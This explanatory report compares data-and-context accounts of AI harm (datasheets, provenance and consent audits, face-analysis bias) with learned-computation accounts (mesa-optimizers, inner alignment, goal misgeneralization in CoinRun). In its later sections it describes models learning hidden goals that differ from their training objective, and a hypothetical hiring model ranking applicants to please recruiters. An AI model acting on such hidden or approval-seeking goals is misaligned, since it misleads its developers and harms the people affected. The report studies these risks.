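# Training Data, Deployment Context and Learned Computation as Sources of AI Risk

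## What do the two accounts claim?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) are built on these models. Developers assemble data, choose a training method and let computers adjust billions of numbers until the predictions improve, rather than writing out the rules by which a model answers. When a model does harm, its makers and critics therefore cannot simply read through the program for the faulty line, and they have to decide where else to look.

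To explain AI risk, some researchers look first at the training data and the setting in which people use the product. This report calls their view the data-and-context account. Others look first at what training has built inside the model, which the report calls the learned-computation account. Many researchers hold parts of both views. The difference is easier to see after a look at how developers make a language model and what records they could keep as they do so.

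### How developers make a language model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer gathers an enormous collection of text, the corpus, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model processes a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the token that actually follows becomes more probable next time. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models ran this procedure for the largest of its six models on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. Software generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on training, describes a model fresh from this stage as having "knowledge without behavior",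 meaning that it can continue almost any text but does very little on command.

The adjustable numbers are the model's weights. A model consists of layers of simple computing units, and a weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. Weights are like the sliders on a mixing desk, which a sound engineer adjusts during rehearsal and then leaves in place for every song. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input. They are like the desk's level meters, which change during a song and from one song to the next. When a user types a question, the model uses the same weights to compute new activations.

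Post-training is everything done after pretraining to turn the model into an assistant or agent. One part of it, supervised fine-tuning, still trains the model to predict text, but on requests paired with good answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researcher's guide to language models, stresses that this step updates all of the model's parameters and skews its predictions toward following instructions. People write some of the answers, and a stronger model can supply others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model.

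Reinforcement learning needs no answers to imitate. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring conduct becomes more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the quantity that training tries to raise:

J(θ) = E[r(o)], where q ~ D and o ~ π_θ(· | q)

Here θ stands for the weights, q for a task drawn from a collection D, o for the model's output with those weights, and r(o) for the score. E is the average over many tasks and attempts. The score can come from a reward model, which is a second network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer, or from a fixed rule that checks the output against a reference answer, as in mathematics. (Direct preference optimization instead adjusts the weights from the preference pairs themselves, without a reward model.) The developer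 picks D and r, but the model produces o, so much of the text that shapes the weights at this stage does not exist before training begins, though a log can preserve it. *What Broke & Why* points out that such training reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes.

Real projects sometimes mix these stages or change their order. Between pretraining and post-training, the K2 Team trained its largest model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, which already included records of agents at work. The team then used reinforcement learning to make five specialists, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with abstaining when appropriate. It merged the five into one model by combining their weights, which took a few minutes, and only then fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations.

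In the last stage, deployment, a company wraps the model in a product with standing instructions, a filter for harmful content, and tools such as web search or a calendar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Instructions and tools can greatly change what users see without changing the weights. Developers also update deployed systems, often by further fine-tuning, so the weights behind a product's name may differ from one month to the next.

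At each stage, the developer makes certain decisions and could record them. That record would include the data's provenance, meaning where the data came from, who or what produced them, and under what terms.

| Stage | What the developer settles | What the developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Corpus, proportions of its sources, design of the model, learning algorithm | Documents with their provenance, filtering rules, saved copies of the weights |
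| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests and the answers to imitate | Example answers, and who or what wrote them |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, surroundings in which the model acts, scoring rule | Tasks, preference rankings, scoring code, logs of scored attempts |
| Deployment | Standing instructions, tools, filters, intended users | Text of the instructions, tool descriptions, records of use |

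Developers differ widely in how much of this they release. The K2 Team published 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 copies of its models saved at successive points in training, logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. For the later stages of training, it released the programs that regenerate the data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release, which includes saved weights, data mixtures and settings from every major stage. Developers of the leading commercial models disclose far less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among the sources. In the field for the most relevant domain names, the company lists kinds of site, such as technical documentation and math sites. Anthropic writes in the model's system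 card that post-training was meant to produce an assistant whose behavior fits the values in a written constitution, and that paid workers help by choosing between answers.

### Outputs and dispositions

A single output, such as a model's answer to one prompt, may result from the wording of the prompt, an instruction from the company that deployed the model, or chance, since a model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed. A disposition is a model's stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones absent from its training.

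Philosophers have long used the word "disposition" for ordinary objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) gives the example of a glass that is disposed to shatter when struck. Striking is the stimulus and shattering the manifestation, and the glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Packing material can keep the glass from breaking, but many philosophers would still call it fragile and say that the packing masks the disposition. A content filter can likewise keep a model's harmful answers from reaching users while the tendency to produce them remains. An object can also seem to have a disposition it lacks. A styrofoam dish does not break when struck, but it would end up in pieces if a bystander who hated the sound tore it apart each time. Similarly, when a model insults a user who has asked it to play a villain, the output resembles the result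 of a hostile disposition but is caused by the request.

Evaluators of AI systems often use "propensity" to mean much the same thing as "disposition". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behavior and distinguishes them from capabilities, of which more is always better for the task. Its test for color preference shows how the same tendency can affect behavior in some situations but not others. A model must choose the pot with more money. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The researchers found that propensities estimated on one set of questions predicted behavior on held-out tasks. They had pushed the models toward those tendencies themselves, so the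 result bears on whether dispositions can be measured, not on how training produces them.

*EigenBench* (2025), a comparative measure of how well models' behavior fits a set of values, offers one estimate of how much of a model's behavior comes from the model itself and how much from its instructions. The experiment gave each of five models the same five personas, among them a utilitarian and a Taoist, and scored all 25 combinations. The persona accounted for 79 percent of the variation in scores and the model for the other 21 percent. Those shares would shift with more extreme personas or more closely related models. Still, some differences among the models persisted across personas.

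Training data can also fit more than one disposition. If a visitor finds a café closed twice, both times on a rainy Monday, the evidence fits both "closed on Mondays" and "closed in the rain." Most people settle on the first without noticing the second. Learning methods also tend to prefer some of the rules that fit the data over others that fit equally well, a tendency called inductive bias. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a program that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. "Go to the door" and "go to the red thing" earn identical scores. Only a maze with blue doors and some other red object would show which rule the program had learned.

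### The two accounts

According to the data-and-context account, an AI system's harms come mainly from its training data and the setting in which people use it. A model learns the patterns in its data, so if the data neglect a group of people or record unjust decisions about them, the model will tend to serve them badly or repeat the injustice. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern et al., 2020) adds that a model is unlikely to perform well where the circumstances of its use do not match its training data. People choose both the data and the use, so they could have chosen differently, and good records can help others see where. One such record is a datasheet, a structured document that states why and how someone made a dataset, what it contains and what uses it suits. Proponents of the account want accountability to the people these systems affect, many of whom had no say in either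 choice.

According to the learned-computation account, important risks come from the procedures and goals that a model acquires in training, which may not be apparent from its data. Developers specify an objective and a learning algorithm rather than setting each weight by hand. The algorithm then searches for weights that score well, and several different procedures may score equally well. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about learned optimization, in which the procedure itself searches for the actions that best serve a goal no programmer specified. Such a model could perform well throughout training and then, in new circumstances, apply the same skills to something its developers never wanted. Proponents of this account accept that data shape models but doubt that the data determine which procedure a model learns. They want to anticipate the risks of capable systems, because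 a hidden goal that does little damage in a weak model could do much more in a strong one.

### A hiring assistant

A hypothetical case shows how the two accounts differ in practice. A company fine-tunes a general language model on ten years of its own hiring records, then trains it further by reinforcement learning on recruiters' approval of its rankings. It instructs the model to rank applicants for engineering jobs. An auditor submits a thousand pairs of applications, identical except that one carries a man's name and the other a woman's. On average, the model ranks the applications with women's names lower. One low rank would be weak evidence of a disposition, but a consistent gap over a thousand pairs is good evidence. Gebru and colleagues cite a similar real case, an automated hiring system that Amazon abandoned during development because it amplified gender biases in the tech industry.

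An investigator who holds the data-and-context account would start with the hiring records, checking how many women applied in those ten years, how many of them managers hired, who rated the applicants, and whether the raters marked people down for career breaks. The investigator would next examine what the pretraining corpus contains about who engineers are, and how the firm uses the model. The instruction might ask for candidates who resemble the firm's current top performers, nearly all of them men. Or recruiters might never read past the first twenty names, so that an applicant misses an interview because of a small difference in rank. The investigator would also check whether rejected applicants could find out what happened and contest it.

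An investigator who holds the learned-computation account would begin by examining the model, because several procedures could produce the same gap. The model may have learned to lower an applicant's score for signs that she is a woman. It may instead predict what the company's past managers would have decided, or rank applicants in whatever way the recruiter reading the list seems likely to approve. These procedures could give nearly the same rankings on the old records but very different ones elsewhere. If given evidence that the managers favored women, the second would favor women too. The third might close the gap only for recruiters who appeared to care about it. To tell the procedures apart, the investigator would record the model's activations on the paired applications, look for activations that change with the applicant's sex, alter them and check whether the ranking changes. The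 investigator would then test the model in situations that the hiring records never covered.

Suppose the company and the original developer publish everything that went into the assistant: every document in the corpus with its provenance, every hiring record, every example answer, the scoring rules and the instructions. Could a patient reader have predicted from this archive, before anyone ran the model, that it would rank women lower, or how it would treat applicants for a job that no record mentions? More generally, what could anyone predict about a model from complete information about its data?

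## Why do dataset documentation projects look for harm in data and use?

Supporters of dataset documentation would expect someone who read the hiring assistant's archive patiently to foresee a good deal. Robert Mahari co-led the first audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine learning experts who trace where training data come from. He told MIT News that one of the best ways to understand a model's capabilities and limitations is to understand its training data. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, starts from the same premise, that the characteristics of datasets "fundamentally influence a model's behavior". They circulated a draft in March 2018 and published the final version in December 2021, with mostly fixed collections of examples in mind.

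Starting with data is also practical because a developer can still change it before training. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that training a model is expensive and largely irreversible, so mistakes are hard to fix afterwards.

### The comparison with electronics

In the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, which engineers can read before building the component into a circuit. Gebru and colleagues propose a similar document for every dataset. In the January 2020 version of their paper, they compare a dataset's biases to a faulty capacitor, because the effects of either can spread through a whole system. They also draw a parallel with drug trials that had too narrow a range of participants, which led to drugs that were more dangerous or less effective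 for people of some ages, sexes and races.

The comparison with electronics is loose because a manufacturer can test a capacitor on its own, while a dataset does nothing until somebody trains a model on it, and the result also depends on the training. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge something similar, writing that components, like datasets, end up in systems whose behavior may be far removed from the roles of the parts.

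Their questions fall into seven groups that follow the stages of a dataset's life. Under motivation, creators explain why they made the dataset and who paid for it. Under composition, they say what each item is, what is missing, whether the sample represents the larger population and which groups of people appear in it. The collection questions cover how much workers were paid and whether the people in the data knew about the project, agreed to it and can withdraw. Creators then describe any cleaning and labeling, and say whether they kept the original data. Under uses, they say which tasks the dataset is and isn't suitable for. The distribution questions cover licenses and other restrictions, and the maintenance questions cover who will correct errors and for how long.

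Gebru and colleagues refined the questions over about two years, partly by testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams were less likely to answer questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers moved them into the sections on each stage of the work. They also worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They do not want software to fill in the answers, because they want dataset creators to think about what they are doing, ideally before collecting any data.

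### A datasheet for recorded clinic calls

Suppose a day clinic records telephone calls from patients and wants a model to decide which callers a nurse should ring back first. Part of its datasheet might look like this:

| Group | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | What is the dataset for? | Ranking daytime callers to one clinic by urgency |
| Composition | What does it contain? | 6,000 calls, of which 240 concern children under five; 120 are in Spanish and the rest in English |
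| Composition | What is the label? | An urgency score from 1 to 5, which a nurse gave during the call |
| Collection | When and how did the clinic collect the calls? | Weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., March to May 2023 |
| Collection | Did callers consent? | They heard that the clinic might record calls "for quality"; nobody mentioned training software |
| Cleaning | What did staff remove? | 900 calls that the transcription program could not handle; the clinic did not keep them |
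| Uses | Which tasks are unsuitable? | Calls at night and calls about small children |
| Maintenance | Will anyone update it? | No |

A hospital group then buys the finished model for a night line used mainly by parents of babies. If the group read the datasheet, it would see that only 240 of the training calls were about small children, and that all of these were made during office hours. Without the datasheet, it might see only an overall accuracy figure, which could be high even if the model did badly on every call about small children, because those calls are only 4 percent of the total.

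The 900 deleted calls are also a warning. If the transcription program fails more often on strong accents or weak mobile connections, the model was trained on few calls from people who have them. The answer about consent shows a wrong to the callers that would remain even if the model ranked everyone perfectly.

This datasheet would miss other harms. If the nurses tended to give lower scores to callers who sounded calm, the model would learn that habit, and none of the answers above would reveal it. If the clinic never recorded callers' ethnicity, nobody could check whether some groups got lower scores for the same symptoms. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that finding unwanted biases often requires demographic labels that creators do not have, sometimes for privacy reasons. They add that creators cannot anticipate every use, that the format poorly suits datasets that change constantly,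 and that the work takes time that many organizations give people little incentive to spend. In the 2020 version, they also write that a datasheet does not verify a dataset's composition and is not meant for tracking provenance. A careless or dishonest creator could therefore complete one and mislead people who relied on it.

### Evidence from face analysis

The best-known evidence for the premise is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. According to *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), their test set had 1,270 images of members of parliament from Iceland, Finland, Sweden, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. Buolamwini and Gebru balanced the set by gender and by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six levels from light to dark.

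All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. Gebru and colleagues report error rates as high as 33 percent for that group and near-perfect performance for lighter-skinned men. An average over everyone would have hidden much of this difference. Two programs did best on lighter-skinned men, but the third did best on darker-skinned men, so darker skin did not always mean more errors.

Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products, and *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) points out that they did not investigate the causes of the gap, so their results do not show whether training data was responsible. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) describes the datasets behind such programs as overwhelmingly made up of lighter-skinned people, which would explain the gap. The 2018 follow-up tested whether hair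 made the difference, because most of the darker-skinned women whom a program mislabeled had short hair. According to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), Muthukumar found that skin type by itself had a minimal effect on the programs' decisions, and the causes of the gap remained poorly understood.

The data could still be at fault if the programs had seen very few darker-skinned women with short hair and had learned to treat short hair as a sign of a man. But a datasheet that counted faces by skin type and by gender would not have exposed this problem. Its creators would have needed to count combinations of skin type, gender and hair length, which nobody had yet thought important.

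*Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) later tested commercial face detectors, which only have to find a face in a picture, and found a smaller gap than *Gender Shades* had. The error measure was 9.7 percent for darker-skinned people and 8.5 percent for lighter-skinned people. Among masculine-presenting adults up to about 45, there were 27 errors on darker-skinned people for every 20 on lighter-skinned ones. Because the two studies tested different tasks, the smaller gap does not show that the industry improved. Dim light raised the error rate for both groups, which shows that the setting also affects errors.

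### Audits of licenses and consent

The Data Provenance Initiative began with a narrower question, whether people could tell where a dataset came from and on what terms they could use it. Mahari and colleagues traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets, in 44 widely used collections, back to their sources, creators and licenses. On GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share their work, more than 70 percent of licenses for popular datasets were unspecified. Hugging Face put 66 percent of the licenses the team checked in a different use category from the one the dataset's creators had set, often a more permissive one. By searching for licenses themselves, the researchers cut the unspecified share from 72 to 30 percent. Much of the missing information therefore existed but had been lost as people repackaged the data.

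Dataset licenses influence what a model can learn. Mahari and colleagues found that datasets closed to commercial use contained more of the material in languages with few digital resources, more creative tasks and a wider range of topics. A company that respects the licenses therefore has a narrower choice of training examples.

The next audit, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), examined consent across 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three public corpora. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to indicate which pages crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should leave alone. The audit counted text as restricted if its site barred the crawler of at least one major AI company or web archive. In roughly the year to April 2024, the restricted share of the corpora rose from about 1 percent to between 5 and 7 percent. For the largest sources, it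 rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent, and for news sites among them it reached nearly 45 percent.

If crawlers obey robots.txt files, Longpre and colleagues expect future corpora to contain less news and forum text and relatively more text from shops and organizations' own sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a more worrying finding by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues that, among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. A developer who respects owners' wishes may therefore collect less reliable text, and would have to correct for that when choosing what to keep. Neither audit tested how much worse the answers of a model trained on such text would be.

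Robots.txt files are also an imperfect record of what people want. A site's owner may write one deliberately, copy it or get it from the software that runs the site. *Who sets the consent signal?* cites an estimate that such software and search engine optimization tools generate at least 10 percent of these files.

Consent is also harder to respect when owners withdraw it after their data has been copied. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a collection of images and captions from the web. For the 50 most common base domains in one portion of it, the researchers retrieved 81,273 robots.txt files, covering more than 1.1 million image-text samples. Owners were more likely to shut out AI crawlers completely than ordinary search crawlers. Some of the files had rules for the crawler of Common Crawl, the archive CommonPool was drawn from. Because Common Crawl respects such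 rules, the researchers suspect that those owners changed their minds after the archive had copied their pages. CommonPool's users then download the images under other crawler names, so owners who have withdrawn their consent may still receive the traffic. This is evidence of harm to the people who made or appear in the data, but not direct evidence of how a model trained on CommonPool behaves.

### Harm that arises outside the dataset

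Harini Suresh and John Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, list seven places where a project can go wrong. The clinic's model could suffer from all of them:

| Source of harm | How it arises | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data accurately record an unjust world | Some patients have long received worse care |
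| Representation bias | Part of the population is scarce in the data | Few calls concern small children |
| Measurement bias | A label is a poor substitute for what matters | A nurse's score stands in for how ill the patient was |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that differ in relevant ways | A fever means something different in a newborn and an adult |
| Learning bias | Choices in training widen gaps in performance | The developer rewards average accuracy, so errors on rare calls cost little |
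| Evaluation bias | Test cases do not represent the people the model will serve | The developer tests the model only on daytime calls |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something other than its intended purpose | A manager uses the ranking to decide who gets no call back |

Only the first three arise as people produce the data. The other four come from building, testing and using the model, so a model trained on a perfect dataset could still cause harm. This is why the account covers context as well as data, and why Gebru and colleagues devote a group of questions to uses.

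Context is harder to document for a general chatbot than for the clinic's model, because the chatbot's developer cannot list everything that people will ask of it. *Consent in Crisis* also compared the kinds of site that supply web text with what people use conversational AI for, and found that substantial portions of the text may be poorly matched to those uses. The largest web sources include news sites, encyclopedias and social media. Such a mismatch gives a developer reason to test the uses that the data hardly cover, but it does not prove harm, because a model can learn useful skills from text that looks nothing like a user's request.

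### The dispute over PULSE

Researchers have disagreed about how much of an AI system's unfairness its training data explains. In 2020 they argued over PULSE, a program that turns a blurry image into a sharp one by inventing the missing detail. Given a low-resolution picture of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man. *Power, Harms, and Data* (Loukides, 2020) reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, wrote on Twitter that the training data was to blame, while Gebru argued that the error reflected larger problems of bias and power.

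LeCun's explanation suggests training the program on different photographs. Loukides accepts that this could reduce the errors but sides with Gebru, because it doesn't explain why the developers lacked such photographs or why nobody noticed the problem earlier. He gives the example of American housing data, which show Black and white people living in separate neighborhoods. One analyst could take this as evidence of where people like to live, and another as the result of decades of discriminatory lending and other policies. An analyst who accepts only the first explanation could build a program that helps keep the neighborhoods separate.

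Loukides also describes a harm that better data would not fix. People pixelate faces in photographs to protect those who appear in them. If PULSE worked equally well for everyone, it would be better at undoing that protection, so removing one harm would increase another. Gebru's position is thus broader than the slogan that biased data make biased models, although her opponents sometimes equate the two.

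### Hooker's case against blaming the data alone

In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, Hooker (2021) disputes the assumption that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset and adds no harm of its own. She argues that some design choices cause more harm than others, and that changing the design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data.

Much of her evidence comes from compression, which makes a trained model smaller and cheaper to run. Compression methods include pruning, which removes weights that seem to matter little, and quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Hooker and colleagues had reported in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) that heavy compression could leave a model's overall accuracy almost unchanged while sharply increasing its errors on a small subset of examples. Errors rose most on examples with features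 that were rare in the training data. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss this damage.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Initiative's researchers and Hugging Face, reports that quantized (compressed) models rose from 1.1 percent of downloads of shared models in 2023 to 12.2 percent in 2025. The people who compress a model are often not the ones who trained it, so the original developer may know nothing about the version that reaches users.

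Work by the Pew Research Center also supports Hooker's view. Pew trained models to recognize gender in images, using equal numbers of images of women and men. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* reports that every model was still at least somewhat more accurate for one gender. This shows that equal numbers are not enough to make a model equally accurate for both, but it does not show that the models' design caused the gap, because the images of one gender may have been more varied or harder to classify.

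The best reply to Hooker is that the harm in her own results can be traced to the data. Compression did the most damage to rare features, and a developer could have made those features less rare by adding examples. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* cites Chen and colleagues, who similarly argue that when a model is unfair because a group has too few examples, developers should collect more rather than constrain the model.

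That reply works when a developer knows which group is short of examples and can find more. It helps the clinic less, because the clinic may never learn which callers are rare in the relevant way. Design also still contributes to harm. Two companies could train the same model on the same calls but compress it to different degrees, and some patients would then face more errors at one company than at the other, even though the datasheet for the calls would be identical. Hooker's argument therefore refutes the claim that harm comes only from data, but not the weaker claim that data are a good place to look first.

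### How widely developers document their data now

The proposal spread quickly at first. In the final version, Gebru and colleagues reported that academics had released datasets with datasheets and that Microsoft, Google and IBM were trying out datasheets internally. Related formats followed, including model cards, which describe trained models. But by 2023 Mahari and colleagues saw fewer datasheets and less disclosure of sources, which they attributed to the scale of data collection and growing copyright scrutiny.

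For 2025 and 2026, the evidence covers openness about data in general, not the share of datasets that have a datasheet. For the Initiative's newest study, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues manually reviewed the documentation of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, which made up about half of all downloads on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. Up to 2022, 79.3 percent of downloads went to models whose developers had both disclosed the training data and made it available. That share fell to 53.5 percent in 2024 and 39.8 percent in 2025. Over the same period, the share going to models with undisclosed data rose from 9.8 to 43.1 percent.

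Some of the change comes from people now downloading large models that generate text instead of small ones that classify it. The figures also exclude commercial models that can't be downloaded. Even so, a person who picks a popular shared model today is much less likely to be able to inspect its data than a few years ago. *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026) adds that developers often publish their fine-tuning data but not their pretraining data. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* counts 46 models that lack the public summary European law requires.

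Documentation varies even among datasets shared for research. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) surveyed 172 open datasets about students and teaching, and 62 of them, or 36 percent, had no data dictionary or similar documentation. A data dictionary explains what each column of a table means, which is far less than a datasheet requires. *TEDI* (2025) offers indicators for comparing dataset documentation, such as whether it mentions where records came from, whether anybody reviewed them by hand and whether their licenses permit AI training. These indicators reveal omissions, but they don't show whether the documentation is accurate.

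Some developers do much better. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model trained only on publicly available datasets, with a public record of source versions and licenses for the full mixture. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte collection of public domain and openly licensed text, used the Data Provenance Initiative's tools to select its data for specific tasks, such as question answering.

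As collections have grown, documentation methods have begun to change. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* describes a provenance standard that companies in several industries are developing, and calls for software to capture provenance automatically. Gebru and colleagues wanted people to do this work by hand so that they would think about it, but no one could describe each item by hand in a corpus as large as the K2 Team's. Software can record which program produced an item and when, but a person still has to decide whether the item belongs in the dataset.

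*Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), an audit of synthetic speech data, distinguishes how an item was created from how it affected a model. A sound test of that effect requires a record of the item's origin, but someone still has to run the test on the model.

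## Why do safety researchers look for risk in what training learns?

We can know where a piece of data came from without knowing what training does with it. Proponents of the learned-computation account think the most serious risks arise in training, because it scores a model's answers but doesn't determine how the model arrives at them. Hubinger and colleagues introduced much of the account's vocabulary in 2019. Their work was theoretical rather than experimental because they expected the problem mainly in systems more advanced than any that existed then.

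### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on how a system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a good design was done by the person who designed it. Similarly, training tunes an ordinary image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier doesn't search for ways to make fewer.

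A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for weights that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. The measure it uses, such as the average score in reinforcement learning, is the base objective. If the resulting model runs its own search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and whatever it searches for is its mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective. The inner alignment problem is how to make the mesa-objective match the base objective, and the outer alignment problem is how to make the base objective match what the programmers want.

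Suppose a developer rewards a chess program for winning. The trained program looks several moves ahead and chooses the line that captures the most pieces. Against weak opponents in training, capturing pieces wins games, so the program scores well. When a later opponent gives up a queen to set up checkmate, the program takes the queen and loses. Outer alignment held because the developer rewarded the right outcome, but inner alignment failed because the program learned to maximize captures instead of wins.

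Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship in two lines:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here π_θ is the behavior that the weights θ produce. In the first line, training selects the weights whose behavior scores highest on the base objective, O_base. In the second line, the model selects its behavior using its own objective, O_mesa. Because O_mesa does not appear in the first line, training affects it only through behavior.

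In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger argued that training could well produce search, because search is a relatively simple procedure that works across many situations. The 2019 paper has a small model of this idea. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the options still in play. Suppose training has P bits to spend and must prepare a model for N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different strategy. It can spend f(x) bits on building a model that does x bits of searching for itself, and divide the rest among the N situations. The total applied in each situation is then:

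(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training has to spread its preparation across every kind of situation, while a model that searches can put all of its search into the situation it faces. Suppose that producing a model that does x bits of searching takes x² bits of the training budget. The best value of x would then be half the number of kinds of situation, as long as the budget allowed, so a model that faced 2 kinds should do 1 bit of searching and one that faced 20 should do 10. The square is only an illustration, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes many questionable assumptions. They also describe two pressures against search. Search takes time to run, so a penalty on slow computation favors ready-made rules of thumb. Training also improves a model in small steps, and a partly built search procedure may not improve it at all.

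They guessed that a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like it to play chess well. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) later looked for this in the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports that in some positions the network's activations represented good future moves and its choice of move depended on them. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple probe of the activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. The network learned this look-ahead in training; no programmer wrote it. The look-ahead falls short of a search over many plans, and it isn't evidence that the network has a goal other than winning.

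Hubinger and colleagues called their work "still only speculative". They were certain that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, but said nobody knew whether later systems would.

### The argument in four premises

A model could acquire a wrong goal, or something that works like one, without running any search. The case for the learned-computation account therefore does not depend on mesa-optimizers. It rests on four premises:

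1. Training selects a model for its behavior on training inputs.
2. Several internal procedures can produce that behavior.
3. Those procedures can behave differently on new inputs.
4. A capable model with the wrong goal can do serious harm.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. One small exception is that developers often penalize large weights, which favors some procedures over others regardless of the answers they give. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of selection very coarse. To reward a model for computing its answers in the right way, developers would need to read its internals reliably, which they could not do in 2019.

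For premise 2, Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which the training data show which goal was rewarded, but the model may still learn a different one. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else turns it on. The model is rewarded when the lamp lights. A model that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light will both press the button as often as they can. The log shows which event earned the reward, because the reward came ten seconds after the press. But training can distinguish the two models only by their behavior, which is the same. A reader of the log could therefore know what the developer rewarded without knowing which goal the model had learned.

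### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested premise 3 with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else changes the score. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The levels differed in layout, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

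The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and crossed obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its abilities in a new situation but pursued an unintended goal.

Counting coins alone would understate the failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

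To tell a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path an agent takes. On one, the agent is heading for some goal. On the other, it is a "device" that follows fixed rules about what to do when it faces a wall or an empty square. They define goal misgeneralization as a low score on the new task combined with

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

where τ is the path, p_agt its probability averaged over possible goals, and p_dev its probability averaged over possible devices. They checked the definition on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths to the place where the goal used to be, the negative log probability (lower means more likely) was 14.1 on the goal explanation and 30 on the device explanation. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69, so the device explanation did slightly better. The calculation quickly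 becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun itself the researchers relied on watching what the agent did.

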